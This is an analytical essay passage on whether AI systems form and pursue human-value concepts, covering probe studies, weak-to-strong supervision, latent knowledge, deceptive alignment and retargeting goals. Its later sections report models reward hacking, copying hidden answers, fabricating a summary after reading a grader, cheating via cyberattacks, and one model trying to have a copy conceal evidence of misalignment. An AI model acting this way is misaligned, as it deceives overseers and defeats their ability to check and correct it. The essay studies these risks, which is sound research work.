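In most models, typical acts of care lay in roughly the same direction as typical acts of harm. This is probably because both are about people's welfare, and topic influenced the activations more than whether the act was good or bad. This may be why Li and colleagues are much more pessimistic than Yu and colleagues. A model can easily distinguish care from loyalty without having a strong direction that separates care from harm.

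Linear probes did not recover much of the human scores either. The best result explained 26% of the variation across the ten categories, and 34% for care and harm alone. Part of the shortfall must come from the scores, because each judgement came from a single person, whose quirks no probe can predict. The models may also encode these categories less directly. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every human moral category has its own clean direction.

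Li and colleagues then trained four models to give the same answers as the human judges. The models' accuracy soon reached 69–78%, but the match between their internal arrangement of actions and the human one barely changed. Good answers about morality are therefore poor evidence that a model organises its concepts as we do.

Successful steering is poor evidence of this too. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used about 26,000 examples to find directions for 20 values based on Schwartz's theory. On a circle of 20 values, neighbours are 18° apart, so the theory predicts a cosine of 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The paper compared these predictions with the cosines measured in Qwen3.5-9B.

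The best method averaged the model's activations over many contrasting examples. Its directions had a rank correlation with the theory of 0.51 in the version trained only on prediction and 0.33 in the version trained to follow instructions. Methods that search for whatever change in the activations produces the desired answers steered the model about as well, but their directions had correlations of 0.12 or less. So a direction can make a model sound benevolent without being related to other values the way benevolence is in people.

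A correlation of 0.51 is impressive for a model that nobody had taught Schwartz's circle, and larger models matched the circle better, but 0.51 is still far from 1. Jin and colleagues had already noticed that security and self-direction, which conflict in Schwartz's theory, had similar directions in Llama-2. The drop after instruction training is a bad sign for Wentworth's plan, which depends on the concepts surviving the later stage of training.

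### Lists of values and unfamiliar cases

Most of these studies began with a list that psychologists had drawn up, and *BACH-V* used a similar list of its own. The researchers looked for a representation of each item and usually found one. This is good evidence that language models have many separate value concepts with fairly simple embeddings. In the smallest model Reblitz-Richardson studied, six directions amount to 6 × 2,048 = 12,288 numbers, compared with 1.5 billion in the whole model. But searching for items on a list cannot show that the list is complete or that the model divides values the same way. None of the studies found a single direction that represents what people value overall, including how they weigh one thing against another.

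It is also unclear how far a direction can be trusted outside the examples used to find it. The reader who expected networks to disagree about plastic Christmas trees argued similarly that, in the training data, satisfied human values might occur alongside smiles, dopamine, money in the bank and presses of a reward button. A direction that fits all the data could represent any of these or a mixture, and an AI that optimised hard for it might fill the world with tiny smiling faces.

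Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the one you really want. If you push the activations 10 units along it, they move 9 units the right way and

10 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.4

units in some other direction. A small push may do no harm, but the sideways movement grows in proportion to the push. Something like this may have contributed to the loss of general knowledge in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

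Some directions also work on kinds of examples that weren't used to find them. The *BACH-V* probes carried over from abstract discussions to stories, and Han and colleagues' directions carried over from English to Korean. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) estimated a moral direction without using examples from one area of decision-making, then used it to steer decisions in that area. In five models, both adding and subtracting the direction moved choices the intended way. But the new cases differed from the old ones mainly in form, language or subject, and people already had settled views about most of them. In a case like Nora's artificial feast, researchers would have no agreed answer to check the probe against.

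## How a weak training signal could select the values concept

Premise 3 of Wentworth's argument is that if a network has a simple embedding of human values, training on imperfect labels will lead it to use that embedding. He gave this step a 10–20% chance.

A developer might show people two answers from an AI system and ask which one serves the user better. The raters usually choose well, but they are in a hurry and tend to favour the longer answer. The developer then trains a network to predict their choices. The network could base its predictions on the concept of what serves people, which it formed while learning to predict text, or on a model of the raters that includes their preference for longer answers. The model of the raters would fit the ratings better, but Wentworth hopes that the network ends up using the concept it already has.

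### The window

This works only if the ratings are neither too poor nor too good. A handful of ratings is too few to distinguish "serves the user" from "is polite". But if there are a great many careful ratings, they show the raters' preference for length clearly enough that the network can improve its score by learning it. Wentworth called the range between these extremes a window and warned that it may not exist.

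None of this requires the network to want to help. One participant in the discussion of the essay rejected the idea that a clever enough model would try to correct the errors in its labels. A model that has only learned to predict text has no reason to do that, and training adjusts it to match the labels, including the mistakes. If it ends up using the true concept, that is because the true concept was easier for training to reach.

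Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the essay, restated the argument in terms of how many labels a learner needs. Kosoy imagines an AI that constantly receives observations, has to predict the next ones, and occasionally also receives a label. If the rule behind the labels is complicated, learning it from labels alone takes an enormous number of them. But the rule may be short for a learner that already understands the processes behind its observations. The plentiful observations then replace most of the labels it would otherwise need. Kosoy was confident that someone could make this argument rigorous, and the argument does not depend on the AI being a neural network.

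The reduction in training examples could be very large. The learning-theory formula that gave 69 million examples for an outsider with 2^1,000,000 possible rules gives about 1,150 for a learner with 2^10. Kosoy's version also still holds under the weaker claim Wentworth retreated to, that only the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, though the reduction would be smaller.

Kosoy added that the number of labels can't fall to zero. The developer also needs some account of how the labels relate to human values, and this account can be wrong. If the raters favour long answers, their labels reflect that preference, and prior knowledge may help the network learn it faster too.

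### An example in bits

Some invented numbers show how the window opens and closes. To compare two explanations of the ratings, count the bits needed to specify each one, then add the bits needed to record the ratings once you know its predictions. The explanation with the lowest total is the best. If an explanation predicts a share p of the ratings correctly, each rating costs on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

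Suppose the values concept takes only 10 bits to specify, because the network already has it, and predicts 90% of the ratings correctly. Each rating then takes 0.469 bits to encode. Suppose also that a model of the labelling process takes 60 bits to specify and predicts 95% correctly, which reduces the encoding to 0.286 bits per rating. Random guessing needs no specification, but takes 1 bit per rating.

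| Number of ratings | Guessing | Values concept | Labelling process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 15 bits | 63 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 57 bits | 89 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 479 bits | 346 bits |

The values concept starts to beat guessing after

10 / (1 − 0.469) ≈ 19 ratings

and the labelling process overtakes it after

(60 − 10) / 0.183 ≈ 274 ratings,

where 0.183 is the difference between the two costs per rating. In this example, the window runs from about 19 ratings to about 274.

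Suppose the raters' mistakes are random, such as slips of the finger. A detailed model of the raters can't predict these mistakes, so it also predicts only 90% of the ratings. It saves no bits per rating to offset its extra 50 bits, so the values concept stays favored however many ratings the developer collects.

Real mistakes are partly random and partly predictable, and even a slight bias eventually lets the concept of the labelling process overtake the values concept. If knowing the raters' habits raises prediction accuracy only from 90% to 90.1%, this happens after about 15,700 ratings. By then, the concept of the labelling process has correctly predicted about 16 more ratings than the values concept has, compared with about 14 in the original example. Whether it has overtaken the values concept therefore depends roughly on how many predictable mistakes the network has seen, not on their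 share of the ratings.

This is a problem for training on very many human ratings. With a million ratings, the window would stay open only if a model of the raters could predict no more than about 16 of their mistakes. More text may help a network form a concept of human values, but as ratings accumulate, it will eventually learn the raters' biases. A developer could stop training before then, but testing the network on new ratings wouldn't show when to stop, because its score keeps improving as it learns the biases.

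The least certain number in the example is the 60 bits for a model of the raters. A network trained on billions of human opinions has already been trained to predict what people will say, including when they are wrong, so it might need far fewer bits. If a model of the raters took only 13, it would beat the values concept wherever either of them beat guessing, and there would be no window in which the values concept won. Real training also doesn't add up bits like this. It changes a network in small steps and may settle on whatever is closest to what the network already does.

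### Rival concepts that fit the labels

One reader of the 2020 essay thought Wentworth's path very unlikely, because a good predictor would have several concepts of what different groups *say* they value. If the labels come from what people say, one of these concepts will probably match them better than human values do, and the more of them there are, the greater the chance. Suppose there are ten, and each independently has a 10% chance of fitting better. The chance that at least one does is

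1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A concept like this is a more serious alternative to human values than a detailed model of the raters is. The network already has the concept, so it may be no harder to specify than human values are. If it also fits the training signal better, training favors it from the start.

The harm this would do depends on how much what people say they value differs from what they actually value. An AI that served their stated values would often do quite well. It would go wrong where people are being polite, trying to impress others or repeating a rule they don't care about. Wentworth's "goodness" also differs from values in these cases.

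Another kind of rival concept is something that usually accompanies satisfied values, such as smiling. Developers can counter these rivals, at least in principle, by adding cases in which somebody smiles but is worse off. Suppose "the user smiles" starts with a 4-bit advantage over the values concept. In the example, each label that contradicts a concept sets it back about 3 bits more than a label that agrees with it, so two well-chosen cases would be enough. But the raters have to notice that the smiling person is worse off. If they judge by the smile, the new labels will favour the wrong concept.

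The same remedy doesn't work against a concept of what raters say, because the label on any case developers add will still be whatever the raters say about it.

Kosoy raised the stranger possibility that a learner might adopt a hypothesis containing an agent with its own goals. The agent would predict correctly until a wrong prediction served those goals. Wentworth partly agreed, but answered that such an agent loses influence over the learner whenever another hypothesis predicts better. Kosoy replied that the agent could use all its influence on a single irreversible action.

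### Using the mistakes to find the values

Learning how people go wrong is not always harmful. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who would much rather buy coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by walking through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who doesn't take this into account will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

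Rane and colleagues simulated this with mazes that contained shortcuts. A simulated walker who didn't understand the shortcuts could reach its favourite goal in only one maze out of three. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumed that the walker understood the maze, inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred the other goal. A program that allowed for the walker not understanding the shortcuts inferred the preference correctly. When the researchers gave 100 people the same task, the participants' judgements were much closer to the second program's.

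The program benefited from modeling the walker's ignorance because its task was to infer the preference behind the behaviour. Wentworth's network, by contrast, is rewarded for matching the ratings, so once it has learned that raters like long answers, it will favour long answers too. A developer could try to extract the judgement the raters would make without that bias, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this would require further assumptions about which of the raters' habits are biases and which are part of what they value.

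### Weak supervisors and strong students

A reader asked Wentworth whether there were any real examples of the window. The closest test came three years later, when Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small language model in place of human raters in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They cite Wentworth's hypothesis and reasoned much as he did. They expected the student to understand the task already, so the labels would only have to draw out what it knew.

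They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. They then measured how much of the gap the student had closed:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% with supervisors closer to their own level. They did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred, where they usually recovered about 10%.

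That last task is the most like the developer's ratings, so the result is discouraging. The task is also easier than Wentworth's goal, because its "correct answers" were themselves human ratings. A student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict raters, but not necessarily to recognise what is good for people.

Burns and colleagues also saw something very like the window closing. When the student was far more capable than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples, because it was learning the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the ChatGPT task and 15 on the language tasks, but they could find the peak only by checking against the correct answers. They expected that with unlimited data, a student trained this way would copy its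 supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

In further experiments, they changed the type of mistake while keeping the number of mistakes the same:

- When the supervisor's labels depended only on information the student also had, so that the student could reproduce them, the student did hardly any better than the supervisor.
- When the mistakes were random, the student did much better than its labels.
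- When random mistakes were added to the labels of a supervisor the student could reproduce, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the noise.

In the last case, the student removed the noise and kept the systematic errors, as we would expect from the example in bits. Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to the text of each question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. This setup is like a labelling process that takes almost no bits to specify.

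Other results were more encouraging. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

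It is unclear whether these advantages would carry over to human raters. The students had been trained on a vast amount of human writing but never to predict the outputs of small language models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may therefore imitate human errors much more easily. The students' original training data may also have included similar questions with answers.

One of their experiments avoids the second problem. The students were image networks that had already learned from unlabeled pictures, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet identified 56.6% of the test pictures correctly, and the best student reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels. The same network reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and that result. This experiment is the closest match to Wentworth's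 plan, in which a model learns first by prediction and then from noisy labels. The method worked moderately well, but the experiment tested recognition of objects, not values.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, similarly recommends against training the student for too long on weak labels. It also derives limits on how well the student can do, which depend heavily on the supervisor's accuracy and its calibration, meaning whether its confidence matches how often it is right. On this analysis, poor labels are something the student has to overcome, so a developer shouldn't make them worse on purpose in the hope of hiding the labelling process. When Burns and colleagues added purely random errors to the labels, students copied their supervisors less, especially early in training, but did not perform any better.

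### A single principle instead of ratings

Developers can also try to pick out a concept by describing it. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, using a principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". They had a language model compare two answers to each of 97,706 questions, giving it one of nine versions of the principle each time. In one version, the model had to choose the answer that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. They then trained a *preference model*, a network that scores answers, on the results.

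The preference model learned to give low scores to answers that expressed a desire for power or survival almost as reliably as a model trained with principles written for those specific traits. It also recognised harmful answers better than a preference model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, in a test of 500 comparisons on which four people had agreed.

The principle worked well only for the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. Models with up to 52 billion did much worse, even though they trained on the same comparisons. This fits Wentworth's idea that weak labels can pick out a concept only if the network already has it. It also fits the more ordinary explanation that larger models learn more from any labels.

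The preference model did poorly on questions about whether an AI should insist on an identity of its own. It chose the intended answer only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has less to do with the good of humanity. When they used the preference model to train an assistant without any data about helpfulness, the assistant performed best after about 250 steps and then became evasive. Adding human judgements of helpfulness prevented this.

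A principle avoids the mistakes that hurried raters make, but the model must decide what "best for humanity" means. Kundu and colleagues call this "a potentially huge problem", because the model's interpretation will depend on its training data and will probably differ between languages and periods. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) repeats the concern and adds that any bias toward well-represented perspectives may be hard to detect before people use the system.

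It is also hard to tell which concept the training selected. The assistants mostly declined to give opinions. One, asked whether it would say that its country should welcome immigrants, replied that people, not AI systems, should decide such questions. That may be sensible for an assistant, but the answer seems to reflect a concept of how a modest AI should talk more than a concept of what is good for people. Several versions of the principle concerned the AI's own goals, which may have encouraged such answers. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test of robot behaviour based on science fiction, later used the one-line principle for comparison and described it as very effective, but either concept could produce good behaviour on such tests.

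### When the raters cannot check the answer

People can compare two short answers, but they can't reliably judge a huge computer program or a plan whose effects will take decades. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name *eliciting latent knowledge* to the problem of training an AI to honestly report what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about this problem.

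One of their examples is an AI that learns to say whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer checking its answers. An honest AI gives its best guess about whether the code is correct, while an *evaluation simulator* predicts what the engineer will say. The first corresponds to the values concept and the second to the model of the raters.

The theorem about flawed feedback covers engineers who make "learnable" mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the AI's best guess about the engineer's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. When engineers make such mistakes, every *robustly capable* AI, meaning one that gets the highest expected score in every situation, is an evaluation simulator. The core of the proof is that the AI scores by matching the engineer, so the honest answer scores worse wherever the two guesses differ.

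This happens in the example in bits after the window has closed, but the theorem has the stricter condition that the engineer must be wrong about some kind of program more often than right. If the engineer wrongly approves only 30% of the faulty programs of some recognisable kind, the AI's best guess is still that the engineer will reject the next one, so honesty does not lower its score. The theorem also does not apply to the window, because it concerns an AI with the highest possible score, which has already learned everything useful about the engineer. Wentworth's path requires training to stop before the AI has learned that much.

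The other theorem concerns an engineer who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, perhaps on code with subtler faults. The honest AI and the simulator then get identical scores throughout training. A training method that doesn't favor one capable AI over another may produce the simulator, so perfect feedback during training doesn't guarantee honesty.

Wentworth would dispute the assumption of indifference, since he expects training to favour the simpler concept. In the example in bits, the values concept would permanently keep its 50-bit advantage under perfect labels, as it does under pure noise. But the same preference for simplicity will select the simulator if a network finds it easier to predict an engineer than to judge the code, and the theorem does not establish which is easier.

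Friedl and colleagues make other assumptions that favor Wentworth's argument. They suppose that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so that a question always refers to something in the AI's model. If Yudkowsky is right about reflective concepts, this assumption will often be false for values. They also consider only questions that have a true answer, but there may be no fact about what Nora wants from an artificial feast.

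Their result covers only training that depends on the AI's behaviour. Developers might get around this result by looking inside the network, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a research direction. In related earlier work, Burns and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on correct answers was 72% accurate on a selection of their language tasks. When they first trained the whole network on the weak supervisor's labels and then fitted the probe, its accuracy rose to 78%, close to the 82% they got by training the whole network on correct answers. Training on the flawed labels had made the right concept easier for a probe to detect, but they still needed correct answers to fit the probe.

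## Representing human values and pursuing them

A network can have an accurate concept of human values and still not act on it. Similarly, a swindler often understands what a victim wants but uses that knowledge to cheat them.

In a system that plans, the world model predicts what each action would lead to, and the *goal* determines which of the predicted results the system tries to bring about. Imagine an AI that has to write a program for a user, while its developer grades the program with hidden tests. Its world model makes these predictions:

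| Action | Test score | Usefulness to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Write an honest program | 70 | 70 |
| Copy the hidden answers | 100 | 0 |
| Report being stuck | 0 | 30 |

An AI that aims to be useful writes the honest program, while one that aims for a high score copies the answers. Both make the same predictions, so either could tell you correctly which action the user would prefer.

Real networks may not keep their goals in a separate part like this. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant expected predictors to explicitly represent human values. The same participant noted that an AI's own goals don't have to be explicit objects in its parameters, and saw little reason for those goals to be related to its representations of human values in a way people would like.

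### Rough approximations and deceptive alignment

In the comments on his 2020 essay, Wentworth argued that natural abstractions make it less likely that a system rewarded in training for achieving some goal X will end up pursuing only a rough approximation of X. This is one form of *inner alignment* failure, in which the system's own goal differs from the one that training rewards. If X is a natural abstraction, Wentworth reasoned, most predictive systems will have learned a basically correct concept of it. Training would then be unlikely to settle on an approximation, especially if it starts from a network that has already learned by prediction.

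Evolution is the usual example of this failure. It selected humans for passing on their genes, but people mostly want other things, and many use contraception. Wentworth applied his quick test for a natural abstraction to both human values and evolutionary fitness. People can pick up "human values" from a few examples, but they usually get fitness wrong until they see a formal definition. If fitness is not a natural abstraction, evolution's failure is weaker evidence about whether AI training will succeed with human values.

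A reader objected that a concept can pass the test even if nothing satisfies it. Most people think they understand what a perfectly fair voting rule would be, but Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining ranked ballots meets a short list of reasonable conditions. An AI system might similarly understand what people mean by "human values" and find that no outcome satisfies all of them.

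Another participant replied that Wentworth's argument doesn't address *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned system has its own goal but behaves during training as if it had the intended one, because it expects this to help it pursue its own goal later. For example, it may expect developers to change its goal if it behaves badly. Such a system needs an accurate concept of X to know how to behave. According to the reply, natural abstractions may even make deceptive alignment more likely. Once X is in the world model, training only has to make the system act on it, and a system with an ulterior motive for looking good would do so.

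The reply is right that an accurate concept of X doesn't rule out deception. Whether it makes deception more likely depends on what else deception requires. The system must also have a goal that extends beyond training, realise that it is in training, and work out that good behaviour now will help it achieve that goal later. These requirements make a deceptive design more complicated than an honest one, but a great many goals could motivate deception.

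Some invented numbers show how these two considerations compete. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify any concept as the goal and 5 more bits to specify the planning that deception requires. If each bit halves a design's probability, a deceptive design with one particular goal is 2⁵ = 32 times less likely than the honest design. But if 100 different goals would give the system a motive to deceive, the deceptive designs together are

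100 / 32 ≈ 3.1

times as likely as the honest one. With only ten such goals, they are about a third as likely. Nobody knows the real numbers.

Training also changes a network in small steps, so the order in which its goals and abilities develop matters. If a network understands what people want before it can plan a deception, early training may lead it to pursue what they want. Later training is then less likely to replace that goal, because it already earns good scores. If the network acquires some other long-term goal first, understanding people better helps it hide that goal. Once it behaves perfectly in training, its scores provide no signal for correcting the goal.

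In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect the better order. Evolution couldn't have made people pursue genetic fitness directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models already have concepts such as honesty before developers train them to act as assistants, so Carlsmith thinks those concepts are more likely to shape what the models pursue. A new goal could still appear later in training, when the model already understands people very well.

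### Getting what you measure

Wentworth thought that the familiar problem of proxies, which he called "you get what you measure" after Paul Christiano, was more likely to cause failure than inner misalignment.

In the programming example, this happens if the developer rewards the AI for its test score. The AI may then be inner aligned, because it pursues exactly what training rewarded. It may also have an excellent concept of usefulness, but training gave it no reason to act on that concept when the two columns differ.

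Wentworth acknowledged that some people he respected were more worried about inner alignment. One reader expected developers to find sensible training goals, but to understand so little about their systems' internals that they would eventually build a superintelligence that had other goals and behaved well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

These failures produce different behavior. A system that simply pursues its score will cheat whenever cheating raises that score, so developers have a good chance of catching it early, while it is still fairly weak. A deceptively aligned system will avoid cheating wherever it expects developers to notice. Better tests would help developers catch the first system, but the second might only learn from them what to avoid.

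### Retargeting the search

Yudkowsky doubts that training can robustly aim an AI at a chosen goal, even if that goal can be stated fairly briefly in the AI's own concepts.

In 2024, Wentworth replied that he didn't expect training to do this either, and that his hopes generally didn't depend on it. This is very different from the path he described in 2020, in which training on weak labels was supposed to select the concept. When asked what his hopes did depend on, he said there was no single answer, because he expected the most powerful systems to require roughly one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. As an example, he named the technique "retargeting the search".

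He had described it in August 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. It assumes that the AI has a concept of whatever developers want it to pursue, and that training has produced a general-purpose search process inside it. This is a part of the AI that can take almost any goal and look for ways to achieve it. Developers would then:

1. Find the AI's concept of the intended target.
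2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that the concept becomes its goal.

In the programming example, developers would disconnect the AI's planning from the test score and connect it to usefulness. Wentworth argued that this completely removes the inner alignment problem, because developers set the goal directly. They would still have to choose the right target.

The technique requires far more from *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside networks, than finding a direction with a probe. Researchers would have to recognise the search process, find where its goal is stored and overwrite it. Wentworth also expected they would have to compose the target in the AI's "internal concept-language", which is harder than picking it from a list of the AI's concepts. They would probably have to repeat the procedure during training, so that a half-formed search process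 didn't acquire a bad goal first.

He guessed that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier to express in this way than "human values", though he had once hoped to find human values in a few neurons. He also thought the method wasn't robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

The main dispute in the discussion of the 2022 essay was whether trained systems contain such a search process at all. One critic pointed out that a model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and most of the important work would be coming up with them. If those plans all serve the old goal, using a new goal to choose among them may not help much.

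Wentworth answered that a system can generate useful shortcuts for many goals by the same method. In any maze, for example, you can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to judge roughly which paths to try first, wherever the start and exit are. He also gave the example of a man whose job, over a couple of years, had included building a prototype of an office, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. People can evidently aim their planning at very different tasks, though Wentworth granted that they act out of habit most of the time.

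The critic then asked which goal developers should replace, since a planner constantly sets itself smaller goals. Wentworth answered that they should change only the "outermost call", the search for a way to do the whole task, and let the system choose its own subgoals. The critic accepted that this might work for a system built that way, but still expected real systems to rely more on specialised skills.

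Another participant gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules of thumb for judging who is winning. If you told it to collect pawns instead, its search would still run, but those rules wouldn't help. An AI with a good concept of human values might similarly be bad at predicting which actions promote them in the long run, because it had never practised doing so. A defender of the technique thought such an AI would still do well enough, provided it didn't face much competition from AIs pursuing the goals they had trained on.

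### Safe behaviour without human concepts

Carlsmith questions whether an AI has to pursue human values. His essay, written shortly before he took a job at Anthropic, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current methods will produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange motives, and that such a superintelligence will take over and remake the world to suit those motives.

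Carlsmith considers the strange motives plausible. He also accepts Yudkowsky's point that value is fragile when an AI optimises extremely hard for long-term goals. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that this leaves much more room for error.

Carlsmith's reason is that a refusal can depend on the action itself rather than on its results. An AI that refuses to lie in this way won't lie now even if that would prevent it from telling five lies later. To do this, it has to classify actions correctly, which he compares to recognising pictures of cats. An image classifier can be good at this even if it represents cats quite differently from how people do. Producing the most catlike image possible would require a much more accurate concept, because any flaw in the concept would affect which image scored highest.

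He imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI might still be safe, as long as the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Similarly, you can trust two honest friends even if they disagree about far-fetched examples.

This is a good reply to the claim that every flaw in a concept is fatal, but it works less well if the AI is looking for a way round its own rules. Suppose schmonesty fails to exclude one dishonest plan in every 1,000. If the AI considers a single dishonest plan, the risk is 0.1%. If it considers 5,000 separate ones in pursuit of some ambitious goal, the chance that at least one gets through is

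1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor" and notes that it would also affect an AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty, which might find a way to take over without lying. He adds that an AI that cares too little about honesty will lie when the stakes are high, while one that cares too much may be too cautious to be useful. He also notes that an AI that won't lie might build another AI that will.

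Carlsmith's answer is to limit what AIs can do, so that few dangerous plans are available to them, and to rely on moderately capable AIs for help with alignment research. These AIs would play much the same role as the first aligned AI in Wentworth's plan, but people would keep more control over what came next. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have solved deceptive alignment. He thinks strange motives would make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and he still calls relying on such AIs "extremely scary".

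### Models that cheat

Current models provide some evidence about how far understanding and behaviour can come apart. Researchers speak of *reward hacking* or *specification gaming* when a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of asking models not to do this. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the figures:

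| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Unclear instructions are unlikely to explain these results. But a model can read "do not cheat" without realising that a particular trick counts as cheating, so the results don't prove that the models knew they were doing something wrong.

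Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked into this in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems while staying within set rules. All five models sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, which AISI thought might sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. The line between a clever solution and a forbidden one may be unusually easy to miss in these tasks, because they call for hacking.

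The clearest cases come from the models' written reasoning, where AISI found examples of a model considering whether an action would be cheating and then taking it. Having the relevant concept and applying it to the action didn't stop the model in these cases. In other cases, models reasoned similarly and then refrained, and often they wrote nothing about the issue.

Comparing models before and after a particular kind of training is another way to separate knowledge from behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article, but the file was empty. It read the grading code, saw that the code checked only the format, and made up a summary.

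The researchers then compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The second model exploited the settings more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. This training is unlikely to have made the models worse at understanding what users want, so it probably changed what they did with that understanding. Part of the increase, though, occurred because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

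Clearer instructions reduced cheating more in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests than in METR's. When the researchers told models not to exploit specific features of a setting, or gave them a way to give up, the cheating rate fell substantially but not to zero. Some of the original cheating may therefore have come from uncertainty about what the user wanted.

Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that is the closest match to the AI with two columns of predictions. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 on statements about what users and developers preferred and what the grading algorithm would reward, then tested it on cases where human instructions conflicted with the grader. Its behaviour strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency grew as training progressed.

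All of this fits Wentworth's prediction that developers would get what they measure. It is much weaker evidence of deceptive alignment, because the models cheated openly and mostly to complete their assigned tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, but according to Rogero, they were apparently trying to cheat on the tests they had been given. Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that he knew of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, and the later attacks don't seem to be one either.

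METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against a user's intentions, and 25 of them involved both exceeding instructions and some form of deception. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR collected only cases in which something went wrong. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often learn from the bad cases and ignore the many in which models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

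There is also evidence that human concepts influence what a model learns to pursue. Rogero reports that when Anthropic's researchers let a model learn to reward hack, it also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. This happened much less when they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Training rewarded the same tricks in both cases, so the difference seems to depend on whether the model learned them as disobedience or as following instructions. Nobody fully understands why the method works, and it has known gaps.

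Less visible cheating would not necessarily be an improvement. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR also tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

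METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.
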